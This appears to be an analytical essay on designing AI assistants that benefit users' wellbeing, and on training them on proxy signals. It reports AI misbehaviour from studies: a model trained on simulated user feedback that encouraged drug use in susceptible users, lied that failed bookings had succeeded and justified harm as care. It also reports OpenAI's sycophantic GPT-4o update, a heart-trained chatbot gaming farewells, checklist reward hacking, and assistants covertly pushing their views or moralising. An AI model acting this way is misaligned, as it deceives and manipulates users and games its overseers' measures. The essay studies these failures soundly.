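The comparison covers answers to people who had asked, so it bears on the benefit users already get from an assistant that only avoids harm, which would have given much the same replies. If those replies are already better than the best that a forum with two million members can offer, a more proactive assistant has less to add, at least for people willing to describe their problem. The forum posts might have been in the models' training data, though the researchers think the models are unlikely to have memorised particular threads.

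The greater weakness is that the judges were guessing about long-term benefit. Nobody asked the 50 people who wrote the posts whether they became more disciplined. In the diet and exercise trials, people preferred the messages a language model had written or reworded, but those messages did not reliably change their behavior. Expert judges may be better than ordinary readers at spotting useful advice, but no one has shown that they can predict who will follow it.

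Kumar and colleagues also surveyed 148 undergraduates on what kind of AI they would want to discuss a personal problem with. Many preferred a friend-like character or an ordinary commercial chatbot to one that behaved like a coach. People may not choose the style that helps them, which is a problem for developers who want to offer coaching.

### A year with Character.AI

Character.AI is a service where people talk to invented characters, including friends, romantic partners and therapists. Its users aren't typical of people who use ChatGPT for work, but they are still relevant to estimating the added harm, because an assistant that remembers its users and asks how they are could gradually become a companion to some of them.

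Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used an AI companion service. About 12% named companionship as their main reason for using it, and their reported wellbeing was roughly half a standard deviation lower than that of the other users. But when all users described the chatbot in their own words, 51% called it something like a friend or partner, so companionship was far more common than the 12% figure suggests.

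The survey can't show that the chatbots caused the unhappiness. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and such people tend to be less happy anyway. Heavier chatbot use overall was associated with higher wellbeing, which is also evidence against a simple claim that chatbots harm their users.

The same team then followed users for about a year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues report that 1,182 people completed the first survey but only 439 completed the second, a dropout rate of 62.9%. Much of the dropout had an innocent cause, since about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the site used to recruit them. But those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and had used the chatbots less intensively. The researchers adjusted statistically for these differences but could not adjust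 for any they did not measure.

Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, after the researchers controlled for initial wellbeing and later use. But there was an indirect link, because people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and intensive use at that point was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. Through this path, each extra standard deviation of early use was associated with wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower, which is too small for anyone to notice.

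Intensive users also spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing, but their estimates suggest that it explains only perhaps a quarter to a third of the estimated link. About 0.02 SD of the link ran through time spent with people, and about 0.06 SD remained after they adjusted for that time. The remainder was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero.

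Another problem is that the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as wellbeing and current chatbot use. Someone who became depressed during the year might have stopped seeing friends and turned to a chatbot for company, which would produce the same data. The trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks is better evidence that AI use can affect loneliness, although its participants were ordinary ChatGPT users.

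Zhang and colleagues also point out in the follow-up that harm can build up over months even if no single exchange is harmful, an argument that does not depend on those estimates. A developer that enforces a harm floor by checking each reply would miss this harm. Detecting it would require looking at how a person's use changes over time, and perhaps asking them how they are, which is already more than a floor-only assistant does.

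### Two state laws

Developers also have legal reasons to do little more than avoid harm. In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars companies from offering or advertising therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists can use AI for administrative work, but they can't let it make treatment decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

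The Act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, but exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy. A user in Illinois can therefore still ask an assistant for tips on sleeping better. It is much less clear whether a developer could offer her a six-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, with exercises and weekly check-ins. Digital programmes have larger effects on insomnia than on almost any other problem, so legal caution here could deprive users of a substantial benefit. That loss has to be weighed against the protection the law gives people from unqualified products presented as therapists.

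California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, and must publish it. They must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state on their crisis referrals.

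This law requires two proactive forms of help, the crisis referral and the reminder to take a break. Both are easy to specify and check, but it's hard for the state to write a rule about when to question someone's plan to resign. The law may also discourage other kinds of help. It applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, and exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A developer that doesn't want to be covered therefore has a reason to avoid memory, warmth and check-ins. Warmth brought no lasting gain in the trials, so losing it might not matter much, but an assistant can't follow up on a sleep plan it doesn't remember. Neither law gives the woman any claim against a developer whose assistant writes her letter and ignores the drinking.

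## How a limited wellbeing objective could be written

A developer who wants an assistant to do more than avoid harm has to decide what counts as doing someone good and how hard the assistant may try to do it. Some critics object to an assistant trying to improve users' wellbeing at all, so the case for trying comes first.

### Why safety rules and user ratings fall short

Laukkonen and colleagues describe safety rules as a "floor without ceiling" because they list what an assistant must not do, but not what a good one does. An assistant can follow all of them and still serve people badly in small ways that add up over years. Laukkonen and colleagues compare this with medicine, where a doctor's job is to promote health as well as prevent disease.

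Users' ratings do not fully fill the gap, because a model trained on them learns to give people what they want, which often differs from what is good for them. People may prefer flattery to the truth, or a quick answer to one that helps them understand. *Position* gives the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting each time and may well be true, but over several weeks it can keep the person from facing the situation honestly. Ratings of single replies would not capture that effect.

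These arguments show that something is missing, but not what should be added. Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theories about the good life but decline to choose between them. The theories are based on happiness, satisfied desires, a list of goods such as friendship and achievement, and the exercise of virtues.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers a more usable account based on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges how well off people are by what they are actually able to do and be. A library book, for example, benefits only someone who can read, can get to the library and lives in a society that lets her borrow from it.

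London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only satisfies a passing preference. A voice-controlled speaker that saves someone from reaching for their phone usually provides a weak benefit. A benefit is meaningful if it improves a person's basic capabilities, such as health, relationships or control over their surroundings, or if it improves the best lives open to them by their own considered values. London and Heidari count a life among the best if no other available life is at least as good for every one of the person's goals and better for at least one. A system that helps an older person with early memory problems plan meals and shop within a budget could provide both kinds of meaningful benefit.

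A woman who asks an assistant to draft her resignation letter gets a meaningful benefit if leaving the job serves the life she wants. The benefit is weak at most if the letter only serves her mood after a bad night. Helping her sleep better is safer, because she will need sleep whatever she decides about the job.

### Agreement, standing and paternalism

People can agree much more easily on what harms them than on what makes a life good. Those with very different views on religion, work and family can agree that an assistant should not encourage suicide. Laukkonen and colleagues concede this, and add that developers can specify prohibitions without defining flourishing. But they point out that rules about harm also contain value judgements. For example, a model will refuse to help build a bomb but may help make a factory farm more efficient.

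The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* argues that the lack of an agreed theory of wellbeing has never stopped people from flourishing, and that people broadly agree on many of the ingredients, such as supportive relationships and meaningful work. This argument works well for sleep but poorly for a user deciding whether to leave a marriage, because people who agree that relationships matter can still disagree completely about that decision. Harm is also not always easier to measure than wellbeing. For example, loneliness that grows over a year of daily use is harder to spot than an explicit message about suicide.

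Another objection is that companies have no standing to define a good life for their users. Laukkonen and colleagues largely accept this too, writing that any centralised attempt "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". They would rather have many institutions offer competing sets of values. A parent could, for example, buy a set for homeschooling from an educational charity. But the company will usually still have to set the default for people who choose nothing.

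Companies already influence users' decisions without any wellbeing objective. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 questions with no correct answer. They made each model pick a side, then started a fresh conversation in which a user leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through. On public policy, three models mostly agreed with the user, one argued for its own view, and two usually reached no verdict. All six could argue either side when asked, so Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training. Across all topics, 46% of replies gave one-sided criticism of the user's position when the model had picked the other side, compared with 16% when it had picked the same one. Language models scored these replies, but the gap is large and appeared in all six models.

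So requiring an assistant only to avoid harm doesn't keep its company's views out of users' decisions. The same finding is also a reason for caution, because an assistant allowed to improve people's lives would have more chances to push those views. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, which is mainly about benefits to people other than the user, proposes that companies stick to aims that almost nobody disputes and publish them. That would allow an assistant to help someone sleep but not to talk someone out of resigning.

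Help can also turn into paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. London and Heidari think this is occasionally justified. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation steps onto the wrong underground train, and a friend pulls him off. The friend knows where the man wants to go, the man doesn't know he is on the wrong train, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the hand harms him less than the mistake would. London and Heidari require all four conditions. An assistant in a text conversation can almost always tell the user what it has noticed, so it can hardly ever justify overriding the user's choice. That rules out holding back the woman's letter until she has talked about her drinking.

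An assistant can be paternalistic without using force, even when the user is willing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations, some with more than 200 exchanges, in which an assistant judged people's spending, dating, substance use and careers, and told them what they "should" and "must" do. The users kept asking whether their choices were acceptable, and often adopted the assistant's standards as their own. Because they had invited all of this, it is harder to argue that a user's invitation is enough to rule out paternalism.

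### Letting users choose the aims

The usual reply to these objections is that users should choose the aims themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues want people to be able to choose between a system that supports their long-term development and one that simply follows instructions. *Position* proposes an optional wellbeing mode in which the user assigns the assistant a role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. The coach must explain its objections briefly, and the user can overrule it.

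Manzini, Keeling and colleagues add in *The Code That Binds Us* that nobody should have to use an assistant for self-improvement. But they worry that developers who build only for people's immediate wants will leave nothing for those who would like that kind of help.

Choosing the aims is straightforward unless a person's wishes conflict. Suppose the woman chooses the coach and asks it to help her drink on no more than two evenings a week. A month later, having already drunk on two evenings that week, she asks for a cocktail recipe and tells the assistant to forget the limit. Both wishes are hers, so letting the user decide doesn't settle what the assistant should do.

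London and Heidari distinguish a person's considered values from whatever preference is driving a choice, and would give the considered values more weight. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review supporting evidence on present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. People often plan to wait for something better while both options are far off, then change their minds as the choice gets closer. The request for a cocktail fits this pattern well.

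But Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that weakens the case for following her earlier wish. Preferences change with age and circumstances, and asking people what they want can alter their answer. Conversations with an AI can also shape their preferences. Perhaps the assistant suggested the two-evening limit, and perhaps she has since decided, on reflection, that three is fine. The assistant can't tell from one message whether she has lapsed or changed her mind.

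Two of London and Heidari's examples illustrate how an assistant could restrict users at their own request. Someone going out drinking might install software that stops them from sending texts they would regret, and an older person might set up a system that cuts off scam calls. In both cases, the person predicts a particular moment of weakness and asks for a narrow restriction to deal with it. The woman asked only for help with her limit, so the assistant can remind her of it once and then give her the recipe. If she had told it to refuse on a third evening, refusing would be following her instructions, as long as she could cancel the arrangement the next morning.

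Without a rule like this, the outcome may depend on the model's own tendencies. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave models choices between earlier and later rewards. Reasoning models chose the later reward when told to focus on the future, but only partly adapted their choices to the person they were deciding for. Models that reasoned correctly about such choices also favoured the future when deciding for themselves as AIs. Such an assistant might side with a user's long-term wish because of its own preference for later rewards rather than because it understood what she wanted.

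The assistant's role matters as well. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of invented users. The descriptions made models more likely to challenge how the user had framed a problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates. In a longer test, one model abandoned its position more often after rebuttals that drew on personal experience than after generic ones. A coach that gradually becomes more like a friend may therefore start giving way. Kelley and Riedl also wrote 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference, such as wanting to avoid injury but preferring extreme workouts. Developers could use these to check whether a coach keeps to the goal it was given.

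Consent has limits even when a user's wishes don't conflict. Manzini and colleagues note that people often accept default settings without reading the terms, and can't foresee everything they will later use an assistant for. A coach should therefore ask from time to time whether the user still has the same goal. *Position* acknowledges that an optional mode does not remove all paternalism, because labels and defaults still steer people.

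The biggest gap in this reply is that it leaves out people who never choose anything. The woman had set no goals and selected no coach when she first asked for her letter. Some of the people who would gain most from an offer they didn't ask for will never open the settings page, so developers still need a sensible default for them.

### A formula with a cap

One way to write that default is to give credit for benefiting the user, but only up to a limit:

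**Maximise helpfulness + min(estimated benefit, cap), provided that estimated harm stays below a set limit**

Helpfulness is how well the reply does what the user asked. Estimated benefit is a prediction, perhaps made by another model, of how much better off the reply will leave the user. "Min" takes the smaller of two numbers, so estimated benefit above the cap adds nothing to the score. A reply that breaches the harm limit is rejected, whatever its score.

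The example has three replies to the woman, all within the harm limit, and a cap of 3. The persistent campaign includes the letter and also brings up her drinking in every later message.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Estimated benefit | Score without a cap | Score with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Letter with one offer | 8 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Persistent campaign | 7 | 9 | 16 | 10 |

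Without the cap, the campaign scores much higher than the single offer because its large estimated benefit outweighs the annoyance it causes. With the cap, the single offer scores one point higher.

The size of the cap determines which response wins. A cap of zero leaves only helpfulness and the harm limit, which is roughly a floor-only assistant. The letter alone then ties with the single offer. Between 0 and 4, the single offer wins. At exactly 4 it ties with the campaign, and above 4 the campaign wins. A developer who chose a cap of 5 because it sounded moderate would therefore get an assistant that nags its users.

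The cap also limits how much helpfulness an assistant will give up for a wellbeing benefit. If the assistant refused to hand over the letter until the woman had discussed her drinking, its reply might score 2 for helpfulness. The total could then be at most 5, however large the estimated benefit, so the reply would score lower than the letter alone.

The cap leaves two loopholes. First, it removes the reward for pushing harder but adds no penalty, so a campaign that was as helpful as the single offer would tie with it at 11. The developer therefore needs a tie-break in favour of the less intrusive reply. Second, the assistant could spread its campaign over three messages, each with an estimated benefit of 3, and collect all 9 points, so the cap must cover the whole topic rather than each message.

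Forethought suggests the stricter alternative of giving benefits to society low priority. Applied strictly to the user's own benefit, this would mean choosing the most helpful reply and using benefit only to break ties. Here it would also select the single offer, since the letter alone is equally helpful and the campaign is less helpful. But if the extra two sentences lowered helpfulness from 8 to 7.9, the assistant would drop the offer, whereas the cap allows a small loss of helpfulness for a worthwhile benefit.

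A more basic objection is that no single number can represent how well someone's life is going. Laukkonen and colleagues say that flourishing can't be reduced to one reward signal. London and Heidari deliberately keep a person's goals separate, because some people reject trading one part of life against another. They also warn that they did not intend their criteria to be applied automatically. Using the formula goes against this advice, but the cap makes the number less important, because the assistant gains nothing by sacrificing someone's friendships for a few more points of health. A developer could reduce the problem further by scoring only narrow benefits, such as better sleep, and leaving out the value of a career or a marriage.

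### When the estimate is wrong

A fourth reply drafts the letter and tells the woman that resigning is brave and that she clearly knows her own mind. It scores 9 for helpfulness because, as Cheng and colleagues found, people tend to rate agreeable replies more highly. The model that estimates benefit wrongly counts the praise as emotional support and gives the reply 3. The true benefit is −1, because she becomes surer of a decision she hasn't thought through.

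The flattering reply scores 9 + 3 = 12, more than the single offer's 11. With an accurate estimate, it would score 9 − 1 = 8 and lose. The harm limit may not rule it out either, because a model that rates the praise as supportive is unlikely to rate it as harmful.

The flattering reply and the single offer have the same estimated benefit, so flattery stays one point ahead whatever the cap. Even with a cap of zero it would win by 9 to 8, so a floor-only assistant that judged it harmless would choose it too. The benefit term should correct this bias towards pleasing people, but it can't if the benefit estimate has the same bias.

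The cap limits the damage from such errors, because a wildly inflated estimate of 30 would count as only 3. It limits how strongly the assistant pursues an estimated benefit, but doesn't determine whether its actions help. That depends on checking the estimates against how people are doing later, which is a problem of training and measurement.

### Other limits on what the assistant may do

Developers can also restrict the means an assistant uses. Five such limits differ in the failure each prevents and the benefits each rules out.

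Requiring **user-set goals** stops a company from deciding what its users should want. It fits coaching and support for behaviour change, which take weeks and need the person's cooperation anyway. But people who have set no goals would get no prompt to seek help and no challenge to a dangerous plan. The harm limit still has to apply, because some users will set goals such as extreme weight loss.

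**A list of permitted acts** prevents the assistant from inventing its own ways to raise the benefit score, such as making the user feel guilty or contacting the user's sister. The list might allow it to mention a problem the user has raised, offer a short plan, name a service or state one objection. Forethought prefers rules like these to open-ended goals, partly because an AI pursuing a goal may seek power to achieve it. People and separate AI systems can work out in advance which rules do the most good, so the deployed assistant doesn't have to. A short list also makes misbehaviour easier to recognise, since any act outside it needs explaining. The drawback is that the assistant can't help in situations nobody anticipated.

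**One offer per topic** prevents nagging, including a campaign spread over many messages. Little benefit is lost if repeated offers would have stopped having an effect, as the prompts in the walking trials did. But some people who decline on a bad day would accept a week later. A strict version would also keep the assistant silent if the woman mentioned that she had started drinking in the morning, so serious new information should permit a new offer. The assistant needs some memory of past conversations, or the count will restart with every new chat. Check-ins that she has agreed to should not count as offers, or the rule would make coaching impossible.

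**Open disclosure** means that the assistant says when it is trying to influence a decision, and why. Current models often don't. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position did not reveal that the model had a view of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 revealed this in 42% of its critical replies and Grok 4.6 in 1%, so developers could evidently make some models disclose more often. Disclosure may put some people off, and it gives up any benefits of covert influence, though these were very small in the trial of covert political persuasion.

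An **easy refusal** lets the user decline a suggestion without losing the help she asked for. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a written principle of this kind, which says a model should make clear any risks the person may not have considered "and then respect their choice". This protects people whose plans are better than the assistant thinks. However, the assistant doesn't ask again after a first refusal, as a friend might, and asking again sometimes works. Users may also learn to dismiss every offer without reading it.

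Most of these limits work well together. A permitted list, a limit of one offer, disclosure and an easy refusal could apply to everyone by default, and all four would allow the two sentences added to the woman's letter. Requiring a goal set by the user is better kept for anything longer, such as a six-week sleep plan with check-ins.

None of the five reliably prevents the flattering reply. The reply offers nothing that she could refuse or that could become nagging. It can serve a goal she set herself, such as finding a better job, and it expresses its opinion openly. A developer could leave empty praise off the permitted list, but something would still have to distinguish empty praise from deserved encouragement, which the estimate failed to do.

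## What happens when models are trained on signals of user benefit

To reward an assistant for benefiting its users, developers need an estimate of benefit that distinguishes deserved encouragement from flattery. They can only get one by training on something they can measure, and they can't measure a user's wellbeing at the moment the assistant replies.

### Why training needs a proxy

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a message, something scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This takes a very large number of scores, each for a particular reply.

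Wellbeing rarely provides such a score. If the woman with the resignation letter is sleeping better in June, the cause could be a reply from March, one of fifty other conversations with the assistant, or a kinder manager. *Position* describes this as a credit-assignment problem. Feedback gets sparser and noisier as the delay grows, and training tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful. If one style of reply left people 0.01 SD better off than another, a developer would need survey answers from about 157,000 people per style to detect the difference reliably, and would need a new survey for every further change.

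Developers therefore use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for wellbeing such as a rating, a survey answer or a model's judgement. Since people rate few replies, developers usually train a second model to predict the proxy, then train the assistant to write replies that get high predictions. The assistant can do this by helping people, but agreeing with them or sounding warm may work as well and is often easier.

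When people rate an assistant's advice at the end of a conversation, their rating reflects the outcome they expect, and the assistant has just influenced that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets out this weakness formally. It defines the user's utility as the sum of the rewards that follow from what the user does after the conversation, with later rewards counting for less, so the user hasn't experienced any of them when giving the rating. The assistant can therefore get a better rating either by improving the outcome or by making the user more optimistic about it. Telling the woman that resigning is brave makes her more optimistic immediately.

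### Users who could be won over

The 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, tested how far training on user ratings would push a model towards pleasing its users. The researchers started with a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the replies that these simulated users had liked.

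The experiments used four settings. In one, a user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as taking drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that failed without the user seeing the error. The other two covered political questions and advice on whether to try something harmful. The simulated users tended to reward the wrong behaviour, for example by liking replies that endorsed a harmful urge and disliking news of a failed booking.

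Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and telling people that failed bookings had succeeded. This is not very surprising, since the researchers had designed users who would reward it. They also tried making only some of the therapy users susceptible, with background notes that described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. More worryingly, even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving nearly everyone else sound advice. It still did so when the notes did not call anyone gullible.

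The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using GPT-4o mini to screen out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying and learned to talk people out of their trips instead, which the screening model was less likely to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed most of the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original.

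When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. Developers therefore can't take an assistant's stated concern for a user as evidence that the assistant is helping.

The users in these experiments were simulated, most conversations were only one or two turns long, and the researchers assumed the 2% figure rather than estimating how many people are susceptible. Williams and colleagues cite a separate experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which models learned to convince human raters that wrong answers were right. This failure is milder, but seeing it in real people makes the simulated results more believable.

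### Two tests on the public

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on user feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

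The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of it they caused.

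OpenAI's automated tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release checks measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users over the testers. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval without being more useful would probably pass such a trial.

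*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when users' ratings were good. It made these promises within about a week of the release, so they are evidence of what it thought had gone wrong, not of whether the new checks work.

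Meta ran a more controlled test of the same kind of signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of Llama 3 on scores for helpfulness and safety, giving the heart prediction no weight, a small weight or a larger one. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

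Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. The model became more cheerful. It also said goodbye more often, because people tend to give hearts to friendly farewells. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger one, and the version with the larger weight sometimes said it in every turn of a conversation.

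Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that ignored them. An assistant that has learned to end conversations on a happy note is less likely to ask the woman about her sleep, so she may miss the benefit of being asked. Even a small weight on users' approval can therefore make an assistant less proactive. Limiting the weight did prevent the most obvious gaming, which gives some support for capping the influence of a benefit signal. Han and colleagues suggest that future training should reward hearts only when a reply is also very helpful, instead of adding the two scores together.

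Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in its second week. Hearts are therefore a reasonable proxy for continued use, but people can keep using an assistant that does them no good.

### Rating the advice after the outcome

One remedy is to delay the rating until the person knows how things turned out. Waiting months is impractical, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcome. In their main test, a chatbot advised a shopper, played by a larger language model, who couldn't see all of a product's features. The simulated shopper decided what to buy, learned whether the product met its needs, and only then judged the chatbot. The researchers trained another version of the chatbot on judgements made before the shopper found out.

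Two hundred people then tried the two versions of the chatbot. They had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot once after deciding and again after learning whether they had got what they needed.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
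| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

In the last row, a product that fails the requirement scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and a suitable product scores up to 1 at the lowest price. The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company relying on them would have seen no reason to prefer the version that gave much better advice.

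The method works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the chatbot describes it. The chatbot gains nothing by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution if the simulated buyer then discovers that it doesn't. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation contains errors, because the chatbot can't manipulate those errors to its advantage. But the errors still affect what the chatbot learns, so if the simulator overestimates how well people fare after resigning, the chatbot will too.

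This is the main obstacle to using the method for wellbeing. You can check whether a television has the feature, but you can't look up whether the woman would be happier in another job. A simulator might do better with narrow questions, such as whether someone with her sleep pattern tends to benefit from a fixed bedtime, because its answers can be checked against trial data.

Other work with simulated users is even further from measuring long-term benefit. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), small assistants trained on a simulated user's own assessment of each reply did better than those trained on an outside judge's scores. But the assessments were immediate, and the final test was a checklist of answer quality. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes recommendation systems trained on simulated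 engagement with videos and shopping. It did not test them with live users, and its stated limitations include measuring "consistency with the learned simulator, not real long-term satisfaction".

### Criteria written by experts

Another approach replaces users' judgement with a checklist. Clinicians list what a good reply should contain, a language model checks each item, and the total score becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instead used language models to write the training checklists, and used doctors' criteria only to test the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations.

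Training a model on a checklist can also raise its score without improving its answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on a small model trained on medical checklists. Its score on criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but its score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, which covered whether the reply got the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When someone wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that the reply should not bury the referral in text. A language model did the scoring, and clinicians might have scored the replies differently.

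The problem came largely from adding up the points. Mentioning an extra medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A wellbeing checklist could have the same flaw. A reply to the woman might earn points for suggesting water, a journal, a walk and a fixed bedtime, even if it never mentioned her drinking. Capping the total would not prevent this, because the easy items alone could reach the cap.

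To solve this, the researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit only when a reply met every criterion in a group. Suppose a model independently meets two easy criteria in a group 90% of the time and a third, hard one 10% of the time. The value of improving on one criterion is proportional to the chance of meeting the other two, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard criterion and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for each easy one. Improving on the hard criterion is therefore worth nine times as much. If the scores were added with equal weights, the same improvement on any of the three would be worth the same amount.

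Each group also had a condition that cancelled its credit, such as delaying urgent care. With these changes, the score on the doctors' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and shortening the replies barely helped.

The results were much better when researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere trained a model on whole interviews. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother et al., 2026) used simulated patients who revealed important facts only if the model built some trust and asked the right questions. A grading model scored each interview on clinical criteria and took off points for safety failures and omissions, which may have made it harder to make up for a serious mistake with easy points.

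To test the trained model, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 120 text interviews, half with that model and half with the original. Another 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the trained model in 46 of 60 matched pairs and judged its list of possible diagnoses appropriate in 68% of interviews, compared with 33% for the original. The psychiatrists playing patients found the trained model more empathetic but were not clearly more satisfied with it overall, so satisfaction ratings alone would have missed much of the improvement.

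The automated tests exaggerated the gain. The grading model chose the trained version in 55 of the 60 pairs, while the psychiatrists chose it in 46. The trained model's lead on the grading model's scale was 0.21 with psychiatrists and 0.34 with simulated patients. Its interviews with simulated patients also had a median of 16 turns instead of 60, so simulation was a poor guide to how it would treat people.

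In 256 simulated cases designed to be difficult, the trained model failed to recommend urgent enough care in 12.9%, down from 30.5%. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that an output filter can't catch the model's failure to ask a question, because there is no harmful text to block. A minimum standard for avoiding harm has the same weakness if such filters enforce it. Training on expert criteria can make a model ask more of the right questions, but the study included no real patients, so it can't show that anyone would get better.

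### Can a model stop at a target?

A bounded objective also requires the assistant to stop once it has done enough. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can do this in a simple game. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to a quantity that also rose and fell at random. Each unit added earned a point, but moving more than 10 units from the target brought a large penalty to the model's score.

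When GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku had to keep one quantity near a target, they mostly did. With two independent quantities, they often began well, then pushed one far above its target while keeping the other steady. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept adding to a quantity that was already over 300 units above its target, and finished nearly 11,000 units above it.

Both models were small and are now old, so newer ones may do much better. Each played each game only ten times, and the researchers did not report how often each failure occurred. The models were following written instructions and had not been trained on the games' rewards, so the test provides little evidence about a cap built into training. It suggests that developers shouldn't rely on an instruction to help "only so much". They can instead count offers with ordinary software, and should test assistants over long conversations in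 which the user has two problems, such as poor sleep and drinking.

### Choosing what to train on and what to hold back

No single signal is quick, cheap and hard to game.

| Signal | Delay | Cost | How an assistant could game it | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Seconds | Very low | Flattery, false optimism, cheerful goodbyes | People who don't rate replies |
| Later survey | Weeks or months | High, because people need reminders or payment | Encouraging people to give favourable answers | People who stop responding |
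| Observed behaviour | Days to months | Low with a connected device, otherwise high | Pushing whatever gets counted, such as appointments, whether or not it helps | People without a device or who refuse tracking |
| Clinician's criteria | Seconds, once written | High to write, low to apply | Collecting easy points while missing the main problem | People whose problems the criteria don't cover |
| User's stated goal | Days to months | Low | Steering people towards easy goals or reports of success | People who have set no goal |

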